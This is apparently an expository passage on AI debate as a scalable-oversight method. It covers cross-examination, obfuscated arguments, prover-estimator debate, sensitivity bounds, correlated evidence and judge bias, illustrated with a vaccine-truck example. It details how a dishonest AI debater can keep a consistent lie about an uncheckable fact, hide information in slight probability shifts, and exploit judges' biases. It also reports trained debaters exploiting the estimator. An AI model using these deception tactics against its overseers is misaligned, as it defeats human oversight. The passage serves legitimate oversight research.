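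Cross-examination raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. Separate copies of a debater can answer consistently only if they all follow one fixed solution. That solution may be far too long for the judge to read, but the opponent needs to show her only the few lines that contain a mistake.

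People can't copy themselves, so the team designed substitutes. In one, each debater has a teammate outside the room. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, Alice's teammate reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Bob's teammate then tries to tell the two answers apart, and Bob wins if the guess is right. A reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any debater with less than a 50% chance of winning should make this challenge, justified or not. The team hadn't tried this version.

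Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give no counts. They also chose puzzles that people can solve by understanding physics and avoided those that depend only on observation. For example, they had trouble with a question about slinky toys because videos showed what the toys did, but nobody on the team could explain why. The question of the truck's temperature depends only on observation, so it is the kind they avoided.

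### Three missing hours

Suppose the truck left the factory at 21:00 and arrived at 07:00. The pharmacist knows both times from the cold store's log and the delivery note she signed. The route is 490 km, which takes seven hours at 70 km/h. In fact, the truck broke down and stood at the roadside from midnight until 03:00 with its engine and cooling unit off. Alice claims that the drive was ordinary and the truck stayed cold all night.

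Bob asks two copies of Alice why a seven-hour drive took ten hours. One says there were roadworks, and the other says the driver was resting. Bob quotes both answers and wins, although the pharmacist hasn't looked anything up.

A more careful Alice makes sure that all her copies tell the same story, but Bob can ask about its details.

| Bob's question | Alice's invented answer | What the pharmacist can find out |
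|---|---|---|
| Where did the truck refuel? | At a service area, at ten past midnight | Its pumps close at 22:00 |
| Why did the driver stop at midnight? | The law required a break | The law required one only after four and a half hours, at 01:30 |
| How cold was it outside? | Close to freezing | It was 11 °C |
| What did the gauge show at two? | 5 °C | Nothing |

The first and third answers are false, and the second is doubtful. Alice loses even though the pharmacist still can't find out what the gauge showed.

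But Alice didn't need most of these lies. She knows what happened, so she can admit that the truck broke down, stood at the roadside for three hours, and that it was 11 °C outside. She changes only one fact, saying that the cooling unit has its own motor, which kept running. Her answers about the fuel, the driver's hours and the weather are now true, so checking them won't expose her.

The lie can still be exposed. If the unit's motor burns two litres of diesel an hour, the truck should have used six litres more than it did, and an exact fuel record would show the difference. So Bob should ask about things that would have been different if the unit had run. The weather would have been the same either way, so a correct answer about it doesn't help show whether Alice is lying.

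*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes this requirement precise for a person questioning a single AI system. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the system answers. Questions that only clarify what a claim means don't count, although they can help the person choose the next check. For example, if a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random has a 1 in 50 chance of revealing the problem. If the unit's motor leaves no record of its fuel, no question about the truck has any chance of exposing Alice's lie, so a hundred correct answers provide no more evidence than one.

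### When the story fits everything the judge can check

A fact is isolated from a judge if everything she can check would be the same whether or not the fact was true. A remark the driver made to himself in the cab is isolated from the pharmacist, and so is a temperature reading that nobody wrote down. The truck's stops are not isolated from her if a petrol station or a toll gate kept a record of them.

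One judge may be able to check a fact that another cannot. The pharmacist has a web browser and an hour, while an investigator could interview the driver and take the cooling unit apart. Checking also gets harder with time, because a warm load cools down again and people delete old records.

Questioning can't expose a well-prepared lie about an isolated fact:

1. Alice imagines a night on which the unit kept running and everything the pharmacist can check was as it really was. Because the fact is isolated, such a night is possible.
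2. Every copy of Alice answers as an honest witness to that night would.
3. The answers can't contradict each other, because they all describe the same possible night.
4. They can't contradict anything the pharmacist can check, because the imagined night matches the real one there.

The proof about the hidden coin therefore applies again, with Bob's questions and Alice's answers as extra moves. Barnes and colleagues argue that a liar must either contradict itself or commit to a full story, in which the honest debater can find the flaw. Here Bob can find it easily because he knows that the gauge didn't show 5 °C at two, but he still can't prove this to the pharmacist.

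The copies can stick to one story without communicating because they are the same model with the same notes, and a model that always picks its most likely answer gives the same reply to the same question. They can also follow a simple rule, such as telling the truth about everything except the cooling unit. Bob may be a copy of the same model, so he can probably guess the story in advance. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no stable equilibrium, because each debater wants its own copies to be able to predict its answers but doesn't want its opponent to. But guessing Alice's story doesn't help Bob if he can't refute it.

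Questioning catches careless liars. Suppose each copy sticks to the story 99% of the time, and Bob asks ten questions ten times each. The chance that at least one of the 100 answers departs from the story is 63%. If the copies stick to it 99.99% of the time, the chance falls to 1%. Cross-examination is therefore likely to work less well against more reliable systems, which are the ones developers most need to supervise.

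Language models can give the same wrong answer each time they are asked, without any plan to deceive. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models get larger, inconsistent errors become much rarer, but these consistent ones stay about as common or become more common. Four types of error detection all performed poorly on them. Different models often make different consistent errors, and using a second model's internal activations to check the first improved detection a lot. A developer might therefore learn more by questioning a different model than by questioning another copy. But this works only if the second model has some information about the subject, and no other model would have the truck's temperature without access to the log.

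A debater can also spread a lie over many answers. Holland and colleagues study a debater who conveys information about something other than the question in dispute by shifting each reported probability slightly in one direction, too little to lose the debate. The total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they let the cross-examiner compare a series of reports and look for a persistent shift, which makes more work for the judge. Alice could do something similar by lowering every temperature by half a degree, but the pharmacist would have no true readings to compare hers with.

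### What the same questions do to an honest debater

Alice's copies make mistakes even when she is honest. If each copy misremembers something 1% of the time, the same 100 answers have the same 63% chance of containing a slip. The team's rules let Bob choose which answer to show the judge, so he can quote the one copy that said the truck stopped at one o'clock and leave out the nine that said midnight. Showing the judge all ten answers would let her see that the odd one is probably a slip, but it would also protect a liar who slips once.

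A dishonest Bob can try to make honest copies contradict each other. One reader of the team's post suggested that he could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest copies would probably answer differently. He could also keep objecting to a copy's answer. If the copy gives in, it contradicts the others, and the judge may take that as proof of a lie. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) tests how models respond to this kind of pressure by following their correct answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" and "I don't agree with you."

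In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the person accepts a claim after enough passed checks and rejects it after a single failure. Longer questioning therefore catches more liars but also rejects more honest debaters. Suppose an honest answer passes each check 98% of the time, and the person wants to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time.

| Chance that a check exposes a false claim | Checks needed | Chance that a true claim passes them all |
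|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 90% |
| 10% | 29 | 56% |

Weak checks make it hard for the honest side to win, and facts with few checkable consequences allow only weak checks.

An honest witness may also not know the answer. Alice may know the truck's temperature without knowing where it refuelled, while a liar can invent a petrol station. The team's rules handle this reasonably well, because a debater who won't commit to a claim only loses the right to rely on it later. Alice can say she doesn't know, as long as her case doesn't depend on the fuel stop. But a judge who treats hesitation as a sign of lying would favour the liar.

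Debaters could express their uncertainty as probabilities, but Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that this fails if the judge just picks the better answer. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, a dishonest one says 99.99%, and the dishonest one looks better 98% of the time. They suggest scoring the debaters by how much probability they gave to what turned out to be true. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater loses 0.02 points if the claim is true and 3.91 if it is false, while the overconfident one loses almost nothing if it is true and 9.21 if it is false. On average, the honest debater loses 0.10 points and the overconfident one 0.18. But this score can't be used unless somebody finds out whether the claim was true, which nobody can do for an isolated fact.

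The truth can also sound less likely than a lie. Suppose the unit really kept running because a passing refrigeration engineer repaired it. Alice has to say so if Bob asks, and the pharmacist may not believe her. A liar would choose a more ordinary story. Trusting strange details would not help the judge, because liars would learn to invent them.

### What researchers have tried with language models

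No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested cross-examination as Barnes and colleagues designed it, with separate copies of a language model answering questions in a judged debate. Some researchers have tested parts of it.

In *Cross-Examiner* (2025), a program breaks another model's explanation into short statements and writes yes-or-no questions about them. It works out which answers would be consistent with the explanation and compares them with the model's actual answers. There is no opposing debater, and a false explanation would pass if the model's answers were consistent with it.

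In *PICon* (2026), which comes closer to a courtroom, a language model interrogates other models that play invented people, looking for contradictions and for claims that match nothing in the real world. The instructions tell the questioner to ask for names. If a persona says it has a job, the questioner eventually asks for the company, the manager, the office and the route to work. This is a good way to give an isolated claim checkable consequences, because anyone can look up whether a company exists. The instructions also list hedging and vagueness as signs of fabrication. That makes sense when every persona is invented, but an honest debater with gaps in its knowledge would show the same signs.

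*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) includes a test of whether models can keep up a lie. The researchers told models to deceive consistently throughout a conversation, then asked follow-up questions, some of which required the model to build on its first false answer. This is easier for the liar than cross-examination, because the model can reread its earlier lies. In cross-examination, a separate copy of the model answers the questions, and it sees only what came before the statement being questioned.

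Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models, the answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they weren't. In two further tests, the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioner rejected most of these defences. A questioner can often expose a wrong exam answer by finding a faulty step in the reasoning, but an invented temperature reading has no reasoning to examine.

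## Can an argument be built so that no single uncheckable fact decides it?

The vaccine batch is safe only if all ten sub-claims are true, so the one claim the pharmacist can't check decides the verdict. Alice would do better with an argument that still holds when a few of its claims fail. Theorists have studied such arguments closely, but mainly because debate can also fail when nobody knows which claim to check, even if the judge could check any of them.

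### A false step that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which of Alice's two counts was wrong. Barnes and Christiano describe arguments where he doesn't. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks some number X and makes two sub-claims:

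1. RSA-2048 has no factor between 1 and X.
2. RSA-2048 has no factor between X and itself.

Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, he would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and if he could pick out the false claim every time, he could factor the number. So he has to guess a range, Alice splits it, and he guesses again, until the range is small enough for the judge to search. That range almost certainly contains no factor, so the judge rules for Alice.

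Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is false, but only a few of its very many steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The judge can't distrust every argument that looks like this, because an honest one can look the same. When Bob presents his proof that the test is reliable, Alice can reply that she is sure one of the steps is wrong but doesn't know which. Every step in Bob's argument is correct, and so is almost every step in Alice's, so the judge is unlikely to tell them apart by checking a few steps.

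This example is easier than most, since Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But the team found that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics puzzles they studied, and saw no easy way to tell these from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long, and two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims were at most as far apart as 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

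Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe from formal logic. To defend a false claim P, Alice picks an unrelated statement B that she thinks is about 50% likely to be true. She then makes two claims:

1. If B, then P.
2. If claim 1 is true, then P.

Together, the two claims imply P. If P is true, both are true. If P is false, exactly one is false, which is claim 1 if B is true and claim 2 if B is false. Alice can split each claim again the same way with a new statement, and after 20 rounds she has 1,048,576 claims. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, but Alice doesn't know which one because she doesn't know whether her statements are true.

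The truck is a different problem.

| | Obfuscated argument | Uncheckable truck |
|---|---|---|
| Does the honest debater know which claim is false? | No | Yes |
| Could the judge settle that claim if the debate ended on it? | Yes | No |
| What would help? | A way to win without finding the flaw | Evidence, or an argument that doesn't need the claim |

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol in which Alice writes out every step, is one remedy for obfuscation, but it doesn't work when the full argument is too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a trick that doesn't require the full argument. Bob chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. If she claims to know, he can catch her because he knows the factors. A reader objected that she could say she doesn't know. Geoffrey Irving, who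 co-wrote the post, replied that her ignorance would count against her only if the two problems were equally hard, and that he didn't know how to formalise this. The trick also fails for problems where Bob can't plant an answer, such as finding an input that gives a cryptographic hash function a particular output. It wouldn't help with the truck, because Alice does know the temperature.

### Winning with estimates

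*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. Bob only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and he can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's estimate agrees with her.
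2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. These imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split.
4. If this new probability has moved in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it has moved the other way, she loses it.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
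6. In the last round the judge rules on the remaining claim, and the debaters compare Bob's estimate with her ruling in the same way.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor each round.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim that depends on all ten of its sub-claims. Exactly one sub-claim is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim 0% and each sub-claim 90%, and adds that exactly one of the ten is false. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. She then picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the judge finds it true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten the judge finds it false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have lost nine times out of ten.

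If Alice is honest and Bob lies about the main claim, he must either estimate the sub-claims truthfully or lie about one of them too. Truthful estimates contradict his first estimate, so he is penalized immediately. If he lies again, Alice challenges that lie through its own sub-claims until he concedes or the judge rules against him. Because the stakes grow, his penalty at that point is larger than what he gained from lying earlier.

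This works only if Alice's argument is stable. Suppose she has a true claim that needs 100 true sub-claims. Bob assigns a probability of 0% to the main claim and 99% to each sub-claim, and says that exactly one of the 100 is false. His estimates are again consistent, and each sub-claim estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can gain only 0.01 in the last round even though Bob lied completely about the main claim.

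Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of getting the wrong value, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. In the example with 100 sub-claims, ε is 0.01 and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 100. The stakes have to grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice gets a smaller reward when the argument is more sensitive. With one round of splitting, her reward against an honest Bob is 1/ρ², which is 1/16 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 100. If the designers had set the factor to 4 for the argument with 100 sub-claims, Bob would have gained by lying, because it would have cut her reward from 1/16 to 1/100.

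Bob can provably keep a dishonest Alice from profiting on average, even if her argument is unstable, with not much more computing power than she uses. An honest Alice is sure of her reward only if she has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it. The protocol therefore favours safety, and Alice loses if her only arguments are unstable, even when she is right.

This result holds for questions on average, not for each one. Bob's effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per step, and with ten sub-claims that factor is over a billion. Constructing his strategy requires the true answers, so the proof shows that a good strategy exists but not how a developer could find it. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors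 on the corrected version.

Beth Barnes, responding to Brown-Cohen and Irving's shorter account, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), praised the mathematics but said that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. A judge could always have protected herself by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and need every step, and the stability condition excludes those. Barnes also thought it plausible that her honest debaters could have found more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence. If so, the condition may exclude fewer honest arguments than the physics debates suggest.

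Another reader asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that Bob has to know whatever Alice knows. If they are similar models and Bob can see Alice's thoughts or context, she shouldn't be able to hide anything from him, but a stronger Alice could.

Even if Bob knows everything, he may do best to give a dishonest estimate about the truck, because the judge's ruling decides his reward in the last round. Suppose the truck got warm and the pharmacist always says "cold" when she can't check. If Bob honestly gives "cold" a probability of 0%, Alice says it is too low, the pharmacist rules "cold", and Alice gains a full point. Bob does best to estimate 100%, because he is rewarded for predicting the pharmacist's default ruling, whether or not the truck stayed cold.

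The protocol has also proved hard to train. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used it to train two copies of a small language model on questions about long passages, with larger models as the judge. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can find, not just the small scale. But a model with about a billion parameters may be too weak to split hard questions well, so the experiment provides little evidence of how stronger debaters would do.

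### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

The protocol of Li and colleagues is simpler. Alice says which of her sub-claims are true, and her answers must support her conclusion under a rule everyone agreed on at the start, such as "the claim is true if most of the studies support it". Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive to errors in single sub-claims, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks the next sub-claim to dispute at random, with probabilities that depend on the rule.

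Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies are sound and support her claim, and the rule is a simple majority. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 of the 99 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are lies. Even if Bob doesn't know which, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of picking a lie at random. If she had said that 50 of the 99 support her claim, Bob would object to the argument, because a single lie would be enough to change the result and a random pick might find it only one time in 50.

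Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Let *f* be the rule and *z* the list of answers Alice gives. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims such that *f* gives the opposite conclusion if the answers to exactly those sub-claims change. Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

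fbs(*f*, *z*) = min Σ*tᵢ*, where Σ*tᵢ* over *B* is at least 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

In the 66-study example, every sensitive block contains at least 17 studies, so Bob gives each study a weight of 1/17. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 10.

Bob also uses the weights to pick a sub-claim, choosing sub-claim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/Σ*tᵢ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion. The lies therefore have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob picks one with probability at least 1/fbs. The sensitivity fbs equals the ρ in the stability condition of prover-estimator debate.

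Over *d* rounds, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false answer, where ρ is now the highest sensitivity the rules allow. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. If Alice knows the answers, her argument stays within the limit and the judge rules correctly, she never loses when she is honest, so a single loss shows that her answer was false. Running the debate 191 times gives at least a 95% chance of catching a false answer. The full three-round argument has 970,299 leaf claims if every claim splits into 99 sub-claims.

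Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions to keep their error rate at or below ε. For ε = 1/3 and three rounds (d = 3), that means at least 22 questions when ρ is 4 and at least 334 when ρ is 10. The proof works like the one about the odd-or-even table. Many different sets of false leaf claims would reverse the conclusion, and a checker who asks few questions must neglect one of these sets, so a liar can put the lies there.

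The bound includes the questions Bob asks himself when he predicts what a person would say. In the truck case, Bob already knows which claim is false, so he doesn't have to search for it. Li and colleagues think a better protocol would need more than yes-or-no access to human judgement. They doubt anyone could read human judgement like a program's code, but suggest some weaker assumption might help.

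### Adding claims that nobody can check

Li and colleagues assume that the judge can settle every leaf claim. The calculation below, which is not theirs, drops that assumption. Suppose the judge can't check *u* of Alice's 66 supporting claims and believes those by default. If Alice's conclusion is false, she has to tell at least 17 lies, and she puts as many as she can among the *u*. The judge can still check at least 17 − *u* of her lies, so one random check catches her with probability at least (17 − *u*)/66. The last column shows the result of the same check when the conclusion needs all 66 claims, so that a single lie is enough to support a false conclusion.

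| Uncheckable claims (*u*) | Lies the judge could check | Chance of a catch, majority of 99 | Chance of a catch, all 66 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 17 | 26% | 1.5% |
| 5 | at least 12 | 18% | 0% |
| 10 | at least 7 | 11% | 0% |
| 16 | at least 1 | 1.5% | 0% |
| 17 | possibly none | 0% | 0% |

Alice can hide all her lies only if at least 17 claims are uncheckable (*u* ≥ 17). The judge may then catch none of the lies, which leaves her knowing no more than she did about the truck.

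These chances assume Bob picks at random. If he knows which claims are false, he does much better, because he can choose a lie that the judge can check. He then wins every time if *u* is 16 or less. An honest Alice also wins every time, since the judge accepts her uncheckable claims and finds the others true. When the whole verdict depended on the truck, believing the asserter protected true claims but let invented facts win. Here the same default rule protects true claims and also helps protect the judge from a dishonest Alice.

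Alice could also leave out the uncheckable claims. With *u* = 10, she would rely on the other 56 studies, and at least seven of her claims about them would have to be lies if her conclusion were false. The sensitivity is then 56/7 = 8, so the limit on sensitivity has to rise from 4 to 8, and the judge has to run more debates.

The majority helps most when uncheckable claims are scattered. Suppose each of the 66 claims independently has a 10% chance of being uncheckable. The chance that at least one is uncheckable is 99.9%, and one is enough to ruin an argument that needs all of them. The chance that 17 or more are uncheckable is about 0.02%.

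To use this for the vaccine, Alice could replace her bare claim about the truck with five clues:

1. The fuel record shows that the cooling unit burned diesel all night.
2. The heat-sensitive labels on the vials haven't changed colour.
3. The middle of the load was at 5 °C on arrival.
4. The toll records show no long stop.
5. The driver saw a normal reading at two in the morning.

Suppose everyone agrees in advance to accept that the truck stayed cold if at least three of the five clues are true. If Alice says all five are true when at most two are, she has told at least three lies. The pharmacist can't check the driver's memory, but even if she can't get the fuel record either, Bob can still expose at least one lie. If Alice can claim only three clues and one of them is the driver's memory, the verdict again depends on a fact nobody can check.

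The other nine sub-claims about the batch and the one about the truck are all still necessary, so the top of the argument has a sensitivity of 10. The pharmacist can accept this because it only means more debates, but she can't accept a claim that is both necessary and impossible to check. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that Alice might have to spell out what a vague question means before she offers any evidence, and a mistake there could ruin everything after it.

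The rule about three clues is such a point. Li and colleagues require that the rule give the right conclusion whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right, and that people can easily see that it does. This requirement is easy to meet if the question is whether most studies support a claim. But a truck could have got warm even though three of the five clues are true. The debate would then correctly establish that three clues are true, and people would still get a spoiled vaccine.

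### Sixty-six studies and one data set

The majority calculation counts lies, but one false fact can make many claims false at once. Suppose 20 of the 66 studies use the same unpublished data set, and the judge can't check whether the data are real. Since 20 is more than 17, that single fact can decide the verdict, even though the judge sees 66 separate studies. If Alice knows the data are fake, she has a good reason to cite all 20.

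UK AISI lists the independence of evidence as an open problem for this reason. An AI system might offer many pieces of evidence that look separate but have the same source, and the judge would become too confident. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they leave open whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. Alice and Bob could debate that question, but that debate can also end on a fact the judge can't check. The pharmacist might not know that the fuel record and the toll record both come from the carrier's office.

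*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. Because the systems share weights, data and training, their outputs may be more correlated than the work of different people. Optimisation also leaves mistakes mainly where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A blog version of the paper extends the argument to debate, which has no good way to combine correlated evidence. So three AI systems that agree about the truck may provide little more evidence than one, and 66 AI-written studies might provide much less than 66 independent ones.

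### A judge who is sure and wrong

When the pharmacist can't check a claim, she knows it and can apply a default rule. A judge who is confidently wrong doesn't know she needs one, so her mistakes are more dangerous to an honest Alice. Suppose all 66 of Alice's claims are true but the judge would wrongly reject one of them. A dishonest Bob will pick that claim rather than one at random, and Alice will lose the debate even though the other 65 would have been more than enough.

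Alice can prevent this if she can predict the mistake, by leaving that claim out, since she still has plenty of support. With 50 claims, she would need every one. Redundant evidence therefore protects an honest debater who can predict the judge's mistakes.

Using several judges helps only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose 11 people each judge a claim correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 1.2% of the time. If instead they are all wrong about the same fifth of the claims, each person is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is wrong 20% of the time, however many people judge. UK AISI says that people's biases are highly correlated, both between judges and over time. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn that human biases can cause systematic errors when people use AI systems to evaluate stronger ones.

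In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AISI, 2025), Irving proposes a partial remedy. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that we don't know which ones. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions, then set the judge's answers to them. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would still succeed under any set of errors of that size. This protects the judge from a false argument that relies on the judge's mistakes, because Bob can mark the questions the judge gets wrong.

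Such a rule is too big for Bob to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. At the start, the developer saves a copy of Bob, whom Irving calls Cliff, and asks him about each question separately, resetting him every time. The developer also asks Cliff about randomly chosen questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff must work out his whole strategy in advance, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building it up during the debate but doesn't yet know how.

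A more basic difficulty is deciding which set of questions ε is a share of. Suppose a survey shows that judges are wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask. As with the 999 checkable claims, a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards that 1%, so the judge might be wrong in nearly every debate. A developer can watch trained debaters to see which questions they end on, but would then have to measure how often judges get those questions wrong. One reader asked how anybody could measure this for questions with no known answer. A reply suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of expert teams given much more time. Another option was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little. That second method would set ε by how large a safety margin still leaves debate useful, without measuring how often the judge is wrong.

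Expert teams would help with reasoning mistakes but not with the truck case, where Bob's right to set answers could be too strong. The same reader imagined a debate about whether a computer program ever stops. If Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question under debate, he can mark every question relevant to that program, since these are still a tiny fraction of all questions. He could do the same with every question about one truck on one night. An honest Alice would then have to prove that the truck stayed cold without using any question that mentions it.

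Another problem in prover-estimator debate is that Alice writes the sub-claims, so she can word them to exploit a judge's bias. Charlie Steiner, in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, imagined a judge who finds cheerful claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. Suppose the truck got warm, and Bob correctly gives "the truck stayed cold" a probability of 10%. Alice rephrases it as "the cooling unit ran beautifully all night", which the judge believes. If Bob stays at 10%, he loses 0.9 when the judge rules. If he gives the new wording 90% to match the judge, he contradicts his first estimate and loses 0.8. He can avoid both losses only by saying from the start that the truck probably stayed cold, which he knows is false.

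Irving agreed that systematic bias can break the method, even if the debaters could explore the whole argument. He thought a better protocol might handle some kinds of error. One bias that worried him was optimism about new safety schemes, because many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research.

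## What can a judge rely on when there is nothing to look up?

Several independent clues can protect Alice, but she may not have them. When the case comes down to her word against Bob's, the pharmacist can assess the debaters instead of the claim. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked when a novice can reasonably do this. His novice hears two experts contradict each other on a subject she can't judge herself. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if the novice can find out whether it is true and esoteric if she can't, so the truck's temperature is esoteric for the pharmacist.

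In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still help a novice choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the number of other experts on each side, their ratings and credentials, their interests, and their past records. He was thinking of human experts, who differ in all these ways, but in AI debate the two experts may be copies of one model.

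### Two experts who are copies of each other

The novice can learn something from the arguments even when she can't assess them. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, Goldman calls the first dialectically superior and treats this as a fair but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He trusts quick, smooth answers much less, because coaching can produce them. But these are all signs of a difference in knowledge, and two copies of one model know the same things. The copy defending the false side may still run out of replies in a dispute about a long proof, but in a dispute about the truck it can always invent another reply. If some style of arguing wins, the liar will copy it, as in the proof about the hidden coin.

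The pharmacist can also count how many other experts take each side. Suppose she starts with even odds and consults an adviser who is right 80% of the time. If he says the truck stayed cold, she should put the probability at 80%. A second adviser of the same quality who reached the same view separately raises it to 94%. If the second adviser just repeats what the first one says, the probability stays at 80%, because he would not have caught the first one's mistake. Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. He also shows that a follower who agrees with the first adviser only 40% of the time still adds nothing if he is equally likely to agree whether the first adviser is right or wrong.

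Goldman describes a guru's followers as the guru's clones, and copies of an AI model are clones in a stricter sense. A hundred more copies would correct random slips, but they would repeat the model's consistent mistakes and lies.

Test results don't help the pharmacist choose between the debaters either, because both are copies of the same model. Good results give the pharmacist more confidence in both debaters' statements, even though they can't both be true.

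A judge can learn from experts' interests when only one of them has a reason to lie. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. Debate gives both sides the same reason to lie. The pharmacist could ask a third copy of the model, with no stake in the verdict. This makes sense if she has reason to think that the model answers honestly when it gains nothing by lying, but then she could have asked it at the start and skipped the debate.

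Goldman's evidence mostly shows which expert knows more, and the pharmacist already accepts that Alice and Bob both know what happened. His example closest to the truck case is a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror can check whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. The same checks would expose a debater who had never seen the truck's log, but both debaters have seen it and one is misreporting it.

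### Scoring a claim when the truth comes out

Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim she can't check today may become checkable. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Most people in 2000 could not tell whether it was true, but anybody in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special way of knowing. A correct answer is stronger evidence of this when the question has many possible answers. A guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten yes-or-no questions right, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the one medicine out of 10,000 that cures a patient.

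Two copies of a model have the same track record, so the pharmacist can't use it to tell which copy is lying tonight. When the truth comes out later, a developer can still use it by making the debaters' rewards depend on it.

Suppose the clinic keeps one vial from every batch, and a laboratory tests its potency several weeks later. A batch that stayed cold passes 95% of the time, and one that got warm passes 10% of the time. During the debate, each debater states the probability that the vial will pass. When the result arrives, the developer gives each debater the logarithmic score that Barnes and Christiano suggested, which is the logarithm of the probability the debater gave to that result. The truck got warm, and both debaters know it.

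| Forecast that the vial passes | Score if it passes | Score if it fails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as if the truck had stayed cold | −0.05 | −3.00 | −2.70 |
| 10%, the honest forecast | −2.30 | −0.11 | −0.33 |

When the laboratory tests a batch, the lie lowers the debater's forecast score by 2.4 points on average. If a verdict is worth one point and the lie wins it, the debater still loses points on average by lying, as long as the laboratory tests more than 42% of the batches and the debaters can't predict which. Multiplying the forecast scores by ten lowers this threshold to about 4%. The laboratory never measures the truck's temperature and doesn't need to, because the test result depends on it and the debaters' rewards depend on the test result.

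Earlier scoring helps the pharmacist with tonight's decision only if it has already made the debaters honest. If a question takes ten years to settle, developers can't use its answer to train a model this year, but they can use old questions whose answers have since come out, provided the judge doesn't know the answers.

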